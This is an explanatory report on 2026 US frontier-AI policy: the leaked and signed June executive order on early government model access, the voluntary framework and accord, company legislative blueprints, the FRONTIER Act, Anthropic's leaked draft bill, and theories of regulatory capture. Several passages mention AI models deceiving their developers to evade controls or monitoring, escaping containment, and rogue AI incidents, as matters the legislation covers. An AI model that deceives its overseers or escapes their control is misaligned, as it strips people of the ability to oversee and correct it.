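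The three developers had taken different sides before Trump acted, and none of them got exactly what it had asked for. OpenAI and Google got a federal government that was willing to sue the states, but no immediate exemption from any state law. Anthropic got an official inquiry into the national disclosure standard it wanted, but the campaign against state laws would begin before any such standard existed, which Anthropic had opposed.

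OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote in March that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". Trump also accepted this in his order and told his advisers to draft a recommendation for legislation, which made preemption a central dispute over the federal bills of 2026. The advisers' draft could not propose overriding state laws on child safety or on a state's own use of AI, or most state rules on data centers. Meanwhile, state laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

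## The June 2026 executive order, from leaked draft to signed text

On June 2, 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for AI developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models. Twelve days earlier, he had called off the signing of a previous version, which leaked to the press. The leak makes it possible to compare a late draft with the final text, which cannot be done for Biden's 2023 order or the AI Action Plan.

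### Mythos and the cancelled signing

The immediate cause of the executive order was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. It could find thousands of unknown security flaws in software, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), and hackers could have used the same ability to attack banks, hospitals or power companies. Anthropic therefore shared the model only with the government and a small group of technology companies and financial institutions. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more companies. Officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. The government was already restricting access to one company's model without a published rule.

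Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed in early May to let CAISI, the federal testing office, evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

Officials spent weeks drafting an order with "extensive input from tech industry leaders", according to a Washington Post report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026). On May 19, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some executives were already on their way. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and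 did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

### One number changed

Gizmodo printed the full draft in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The table compares it with the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks.

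| Subject | Leaked draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered model | Up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Who decides what a "covered frontier model" is | The NSA director, in consultation with other officials | Same wording |
| Basis for the decision | A classified process for measuring cyber capabilities | Same wording |
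| Vetting | No use of the word. Agencies "assess" models and receive "access" | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorized by this section | Same wording |
| Who designs the framework | Federal agencies "with AI developers", within 60 days | Same wording |
| Role of NIST, which houses CAISI | Agencies consult its director | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director |

The two texts differ in about a dozen places, but most of the edits are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government". Only the cut from 90 days to 30 clearly affects what developers would do. The change to NIST's role might reflect the Commerce Department's wish to keep control of model testing, which intelligence agencies also wanted. It could equally be a lawyer's correction, since NIST is part of Commerce.

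In both texts, the access period comes before a model's release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports generally described it as coming before public release, but the public might have to wait longer because trusted partners get the model first. Neither text covers what happens if the government finds a model dangerous.

Neither the leaked draft nor the signed order defines a covered frontier model. Biden's order included a published compute threshold, but Trump's has the NSA director set the threshold using classified tests. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate".

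The signed order kept the leaked draft's licensing clause word for word. Under the clause, nothing in that section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause only limits how agencies may read the section, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

The draft also helps in checking later claims of credit. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the licensing clause, and that Sacks had secured the 30-day period and a voluntary framework. But the draft already had the clause and a voluntary framework, so Sacks could not have won either after the cancelled signing. He and Baasch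 may have asked for them earlier. Officials also had their own reason to rule out licensing. In mid-May, Kevin Hassett, the council's director, had suggested that the government might approve AI models much as it approves drugs, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had rebuked him on social media.

Another possible source of the early-access idea is a proposal in Lawfare by Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, and Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who led the drafting of the AI Action Plan. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft's access period as similar to the time to "kick the tires" that Frazier and Ball had called for, and the draft as an extension of CAISI's existing agreements with developers. Officials could have taken the idea from either the proposal or the agreements without a company proposing any text.

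### Who objected, and to what

Frontier developers did not oppose the draft as a group. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in Politico, in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, that OpenAI supported the draft's general approach. Anthropic also favored the voluntary system, according to Kahn, and publicly welcomed the signed order.

Accounts conflict on when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke to Trump. The Washington Post reported that both men had warned him that the new system could slow AI development. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that they spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before he announced the postponement. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports their denials. Musk wrote that he still did not know what was in the order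 and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg's call also came afterward. The Post put the calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had spoken to reporters but before he told his staff that the order could not go ahead. The calls may therefore have reinforced a decision he had already made.

The objections of Sacks, an investor and informal adviser rather than a frontier developer, are much better documented. Officials had briefed him that week, and he had said he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter access period. By Wednesday night he was raising concerns, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling White House staff. He argued that companies were already cooperating with the government and that reviews would slow them in the race with China. He also warned that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice, or that a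 future administration could abuse it.

Sacks said the order could hold up small updates to existing models. The officials who had worked on the draft replied that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not be delayed. They also pointed out that the order would not bind future administrations. That fairly answers the fear that this order would tie companies to a stricter regime later, but it also means the licensing clause gives companies no lasting protection.

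Several other requests came from people whom reporters did not name:

- **A shorter period.** Three people told Politico that "industry officials" wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.
- **Intelligence agencies in charge.** One person said industry officials wanted the intelligence community to lead the reviews. The draft already gave the NSA director the decision on which models to cover, but intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role for themselves.
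- **The Treasury's role.** A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws, which is normally a job for cybersecurity agencies. The signed order kept the Treasury in that role.
- **Sharing with allies.** The same source asked whether developers could let allied governments test a model during the 90 days. The signed order does not answer this.

Nobody has publicly identified the companies behind the 14-day request. Even OpenAI or Anthropic could have wanted a shorter period while supporting the order as a whole.

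Trump may also have had reasons unrelated to any company's objections. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

Other groups wanted a stricter order. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president that week to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security, a power that neither the leaked draft nor the signed order gave it.

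### From 90 days to 30

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever because models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt there was "enough industry buy-in" for a 30-day period, WIRED's sources said, and aides finished the wording the next morning.

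The unnamed industry officials had wanted to cut the period by 76 days, and Trump cut it by 60, about four-fifths of what they wanted. The two drafts, together with reports from officials and others about what happened between them, are good evidence that industry pressure helped change the text. But the people who explained the change were mostly anonymous, and some had reason to present it as their own victory. No company letter proposing 30 days is public, and the number is too common to trace to a particular author.

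There was also a practical case for a shorter period. Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying that developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein questioned whether CAISI had the staff to review so many models over 90-day periods, but they thought the security benefits of the original draft outweighed its drawbacks.

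Comparing the two versions shows only what changed in the last twelve days. The Post's account suggests companies had already influenced the draft before it leaked, so the May version is not what officials would have written alone. If a company supplied a sentence in April that stayed in both versions, the comparison would not reveal that company's influence.

### A framework written with developers

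The order told agencies to "design" a framework "with AI developers" and left most of the practical details to that framework. Biden had told some agencies to consult companies, but Trump made companies partners in designing the process that would apply to them. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by early July the government and the companies were negotiating tests, timelines and rules on access.

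Later that month, the National Cyber Director's office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reports that the three developers commented on a draft. Semafor reported on August 4 that the developers had not yet seen details of the framework. All three reports could be true if officials revised the draft after receiving the edits.

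The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and went over it with companies on August 4. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The order made only the testing process classified, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

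Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. Companies were encouraged to submit models nearly ready for release.

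The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download, although the order made no distinction between open and closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favors open models. He met Trump the week before the August meeting, which Nvidia staff attended. These contacts came after the three developers had edited the draft, and no one has reported who asked for the exclusion. Nolan found that some developers of open models were unhappy with it because they feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The exclusion also covers Chinese open models, which were among Washington's main worries.

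The evidence for the framework is almost the opposite of the evidence for the order. Three companies reportedly sent edits to the officials writing the framework, but the draft, the edits and the final text are all secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies corrected technical errors or rewrote the rules.

On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, organized a letter to Trump calling for the framework's release (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, also objected to the secrecy and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Industry sources told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework.

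Companies face no penalty for staying out of the voluntary process, but Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that does so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. The administration has also acted outside that process. By July, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

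### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump signed a separate voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which includes Musk's xAI. The companies promised internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The June order was about government access to models and did not call for audits or board reviews, so the accord went beyond the framework that Trump had told agencies to design.

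Anthropic had already been calling for mandatory audits, but the accord promises only voluntary ones. No public draft or company proposal shows where the accord's wording came from, so the audit promise is evidence only of a shared idea.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House then published. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

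The promise on board oversight is looser. The companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. All these commitments are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported in September that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

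## Bill text and blueprints that companies sent to Congress in 2026

Developers could opt out of both the June order's testing process and the September accord, and only an act of Congress could bind them all. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law on frontier AI, and Anthropic then wrote its own bill and showed it to congressional offices. Meanwhile, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, were drafting their own bill. The company and House texts share a good deal of wording, much of it from California's SB 53.

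### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on June 2, the day Trump signed his order. Its main idea is "reverse federalism", in which states write similar laws first and Congress then adopts what they have in common. Congress would also override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of a consensus, which it had helped to create by lobbying New York's governor to match California. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) again presented the three laws as progress towards a common baseline.

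OpenAI also asked for a mandatory CAISI test of the most capable models before public release, although in 2025 it had wanted such tests to be voluntary. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

Under OpenAI's proposal, outside auditors would check every year whether large developers were following their own safety frameworks, and organizations certified by CAISI would carry out separate technical assessments. OpenAI wanted those assessments to start with recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It also proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, a rule that would favor companies already working with government testers.

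*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line review for the Institute for Security and Technology, warned that Congress could override state laws at once, while CAISI might need years to develop tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Until then, the state rules would be gone and the federal ones would not yet work. Khan also noted that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although its proposals on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework would not notice if the company redacted too much from its public reports.

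### Anthropic's framework

Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* and an essay in which Amodei called the framework a "legislative proposal". The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's, but the financial tests would exempt most smaller developers.

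Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's risk estimate. This is a tougher check than a compliance audit, which a company could pass by following a weak framework.

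Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, that a common industry fund pay the evaluators, and that the government explore licensing.

Anthropic was less definite about how to stop a dangerous model. It wanted the government to have some way to "block or deter" releases and offered legislators several options. An agency might ban a company from releasing new models until it fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To guard against abuse, legislators could require the agency to sue rather than act alone, though Anthropic suggested allowing temporary measures in an emergency.

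It was much firmer on preemption. It said Congress should override state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only on the subjects that law covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quoted the company as saying preemption should be "surgical".

### Two versions of a House bill

On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and its subjects ranged from school courses to data center cooling. Its most disputed part would impose federal duties on large frontier developers and, in exchange, bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the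 development of AI models.

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, pointed out that this would block state laws on the development of any model, not just frontier ones. States could still regulate what happened after release, through measures such as laws on deepfakes or chatbot disclosure. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

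The sponsors asked for comments and seven weeks later introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares the two House texts with the two company plans. Its information on the state laws that the FRONTIER Act would override comes from a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

| Subject | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2 | House draft, June 4 | Anthropic's framework, June 10 | FRONTIER Act, July 23 |
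|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Annual audits, plus assessments by CAISI-certified organizations | Two audits a year by licensed organizations | Regular reviews by an independent evaluator, with licensing to be explored | Annual audits. The largest developers also need licensed evaluators, who report at least every six months |
| Reports of safety incidents | Required, with no deadline given | Required | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
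| Stopping a dangerous model | CAISI can only recommend changes | No section on emergency orders | Several options, from agency bans to lawsuits | Emergency order by the commerce secretary |
| State laws | Override those on the same frontier risks | Override those on developing any AI model, for three years | Override narrowly, and only for a strong federal law | Override new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

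The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside checks. Developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework was good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

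An evaluator could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This risk gives evaluators a reason to be strict. They would otherwise face few consequences, because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first available evaluator to start evaluations. If Commerce used all its time, evaluations might not start until about 18 months after the bill became law, or later. State laws would have to stay in force until then to avoid the gap that Khan described.

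The sponsors were stricter than Anthropic on several points. They gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. California requires companies to report stolen model weights only if someone was hurt. Both Anthropic and the House sponsors dropped that condition, but Anthropic kept a similar one for loss of control and the sponsors did not. The FRONTIER Act is more rigid than Anthropic's plan in one respect, because it would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. Anthropic had warned that dangerous models might need less compute over time.

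### Similar words and close dates

The order of publication does not reliably show who influenced whom. The House draft is time-stamped 9:26 a.m. on June 2, so its drafters had nearly finished when OpenAI published its blueprint that day. They could not have worked from Anthropic's published framework, which came out the following week. According to LawAI, a research group on AI law, the draft followed months of negotiation between Obernolte and Trahan, and Trahan had decided to support it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The companies may have sent lawmakers their ideas privately before publishing them. Khan noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman met congressional leaders that same week.

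Illinois's SB 315, which was public, explains some of the overlap better. IAPP's *A view from DC* said it was probably no coincidence that the House draft appeared so soon after Illinois's legislature passed the bill, and described the draft's evaluators as an expansion of the bill's audits. OpenAI had also recommended the Illinois bill as a model, but the House sponsors could have read it themselves.

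The changes between June and July look like stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer" to evade controls, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The June draft has no such clause, but Anthropic's framework, published between the two, has almost the same one. The July definition of catastrophic risk also added the phrase "development, storage, use, or deployment", which is in Anthropic's framework.

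But both passages were already in SB 53, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that it had followed California's definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's wording on deception is closer to California's than to Anthropic's. California's law refers to "the controls or monitoring of its frontier developer" and the House bill to those "of such developer", while Anthropic shortened this to "its controls or monitoring". The House drafters most likely went back to the state law. If a company encouraged them to do so, the text doesn't show which one.

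It is less clear whether Anthropic's proposal led to the emergency order. The June draft's table of contents lists no such power, on June 10 Anthropic called for a way to block models, and the July bill included one. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence, but the sponsors had been collecting comments from everyone, and the version they chose gave companies less protection than Anthropic's options. Under the bill, the secretary could suspend a model without going to court first, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

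### The bill Anthropic wrote

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Reuters' summary, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

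Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. The term "enumerated risk" comes from Anthropic's framework. The rule on payment and the 72-hour limit both have counterparts in the FRONTIER Act, which the House sponsors had published about three months earlier, so on these points Anthropic may have borrowed from Congress. (Bans on paying auditors by result are also common in other industries.)

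An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the company's framework, but the bill was weaker than the framework in several places. The table draws on Hashim's account of the bill and on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be an evaluator | Evaluators certify their independence, and the government explores licensing and ratings | Evaluators register and certify themselves, with no license or standards |
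| Grounds for action against a model | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold |
| Who can block a model | An agency, or a court if legislators prefer | Only a federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Weight of an evaluator's finding | Can itself justify action | The court owes it no deference |
| Changes to the rules | An agency reviews coverage every year and may write further rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
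| State laws | Overridden narrowly, and only by a strong federal law | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. States also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic had already listed court enforcement as an option in June, so the draft bill's lawsuit requirement did not reverse its position. The bigger change was in what Commerce would have to prove. One safeguard suggested in the framework would have barred the agency from acting on its own view of the risk and required it to rely on specific violations, which could include an evaluator's finding. Under the draft bill, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question afresh. This would be much harder for an agency with few technical staff.

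The bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim praised its rules on company security and how it dealt with automated AI research and models that escape containment.

### The critics and the replies

Critics objected most to the evaluators, the court process and the preemption clause. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about this evaluator shopping in June and suggested remedies, which the draft bill left out.

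Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that a judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but that the bill did not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. The judge would still hear about the danger, because Commerce would have to prove it, but the instruction could lead the judge to favor the developer in a close case. Calvin also thought the limits on states would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

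Hashim argued that the bill was too rigid, given how quickly Anthropic expected AI to improve. If Congress overrode the state laws and Commerce could not update the federal one, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim also thought the bill came at a bad time. Incidents with rogue AI systems over the summer had increased support for regulation, yet the bill Anthropic offered in the autumn was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which dated from July, before that increase.

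Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework "could look like in bill form", and that Anthropic had shared the text with only a few offices. He added that the text did not include everything the company wanted. He said its preemption section let states protect children and whistleblowers, kept state liability law, and resolved unclear wording in the states' favor, but he agreed that the section needed to be more precise.

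Cimino defended the court process as a guard against abuse and compared it with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He said the threshold for using the power should not be so high that the government never used it. He also said the bill would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place, but Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Both statements can be right only if that ban had exceptions.

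Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace safety because some mistakes with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He argued that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend its decision in court afterwards, as it could under the FRONTIER Act. He said the government had already acted this way when it intervened over Anthropic's Fable 5 model, but without a proper legal procedure. That experience may explain the caution in Anthropic's draft bill, which Hashim described as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary orders, but its draft would also have protected a developer whose model warranted an order.

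Mowshowitz also worried that the bill would become an anchor in negotiations. Lobbyists usually ask for more than they expect to get, so legislators might take Anthropic's text as the strictest law that a safety-minded company wanted. Cimino pointed out that the text was incomplete, but the risk remains because an office that receives a full bill can't see what the company left out.

Amodei went further than Cimino in December, when he called the preemption clause too broad and said he had not read the draft, though he says he read SB 1047 repeatedly in 2024. When the federal draft leaked, Anthropic's spokesperson had called its contents "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. Within about seven weeks, the company had moved from defending the text to distancing its chief executive from it. If Amodei's statement is true, as it may well be, Anthropic offered Congress a law for the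 whole industry that its chief executive had not read.

### How the harm threshold reached Congress

Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law, and the texts support this. The figures of 50 casualties (lowered from 100 late in the drafting) and $1 billion come from SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan used both figures in their June draft. Anthropic then recommended California's definition in its framework, the House sponsors kept the figures in the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic put them in its own bill. By the time lawmakers saw Anthropic's version, the threshold had been in a House text for months.

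Under California's SB 53, the threshold determines which dangers a developer must plan for in its safety framework, but no official can use the law to take a model off the market. In the federal texts, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill, the threshold also determines when the government can block a model. If officials expected a model to kill 40 people and cause $800 million in damage, neither text would let them block it, because the harm would be below the limits for deaths and damage.

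Cimino therefore explained where the number came from but not why it suited this purpose. California's legislators chose it for a disclosure law. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz replied that the figures had always been a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher, and that the political balance had since changed.

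### After the leak

Anthropic promised to revise its preemption language, in particular to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its own models. No revised text appears to be public.

According to Punchbowl's sources, as summarized in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, the three senators had nearly agreed on a bill about advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted to require companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, which would have made the bill stricter. It also reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, a change that would have made the bill weaker. Both positions fit the company's earlier texts. If the anonymous sources are right, Anthropic's objections delayed the bill, which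 is more influence than its leaked draft is known to have had.

Outsiders have unusually good evidence of what the leaked bill said and that it reached Congress, because Anthropic confirmed that the text was its own and that congressional offices had received it. They have no testimony from those offices and no later bill with wording that could only have come from Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act came too early to show any effect from the October text, although its drafters may have seen other material from the company.

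The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and has not become law. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes Trahan's revised version and two newer Senate proposals. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, much like the licensing that the 2023 frontier AI paper had raised as an option. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. All three would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft would both have overridden stronger state laws, but none of these three would. None of the three has passed, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse unless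 a member reintroduces it.

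## Whether this influence is regulatory capture

Some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of using safety concerns to shut out its competitors, as Earle reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). Safety advocates, however, thought the bill Anthropic wrote would restrain developers too little. Either complaint could be a charge of regulatory capture, because an industry can shape rules to be too strict for its rivals or too weak for itself. Scholars disagree about how much proof the term requires.

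### Three accounts of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that an industry generally acquires regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments can do things for companies that companies cannot do for themselves, such as keeping newcomers out of a market. Stigler listed four favors an industry might want: subsidies, limits on new entrants, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought established companies would usually prefer limits on entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that share it.

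Companies can win favorable rules even though customers far outnumber them. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. Few customers would write to a legislator about a dollar, but each company could spend millions on lobbying and still profit.

According to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), most people who discuss capture in AI have Stigler's version in mind. Later scholars also studied industries that want less regulation. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies weaken the rules that apply to them.

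Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School proposed a stricter test in their 2013 book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They thought scholars had been too quick to allege capture whenever a rule suited an industry. Under their test, the accuser has to show three things:

- **A defeated public interest.** The policy harms an interest of the public that the accuser has defined clearly enough for others to dispute.
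- **Intent.** The industry wanted to move the policy towards its own interest.
- **Action.** Something the industry did caused the policy to move.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished two degrees of capture. In weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all.

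Influence alone doesn't meet this test. Suppose Northlake, the imaginary AI company, writes a clause requiring every developer to report stolen model weights within a day, and a committee adopts it word for word. Northlake has then dictated the rule's wording, but the public has probably gained. Legislators can also write a useless safety rule without any company's help, which is a failure but not capture. Sometimes a company asks for a harmful rule that officials had already decided on. The Trump administration wanted faster energy permits before AI companies asked for them, so even someone who thinks those permits harm the public would struggle to show that the companies caused the policy.

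A third account attributes capture to a shared outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for what he thought happened to American financial regulators before the 2008 crisis. In his view, they came to see markets as bankers did because they identified with bankers, admired them or moved in the same circles, so nobody had to threaten or pay them. Cultural capture is hard to fit into the strict test because the companies may not have intended it. It is also hard to distinguish from honest persuasion, since an official may agree with OpenAI about how to test a model because OpenAI is right. Agreement is more suspicious when independent specialists have seen the same evidence and disagree with the company.

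### What the experts feared

Wei and colleagues used a definition close to Carpenter's but did not separately require proof of intent. They counted a policy as captured if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people who worked on policy in the EU or the UK. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

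Most of the experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point, although many were worried about how much influence the industry had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, higher compute thresholds, and duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of its developer. (OpenAI had asked the EU for something like the last of these in 2022.)

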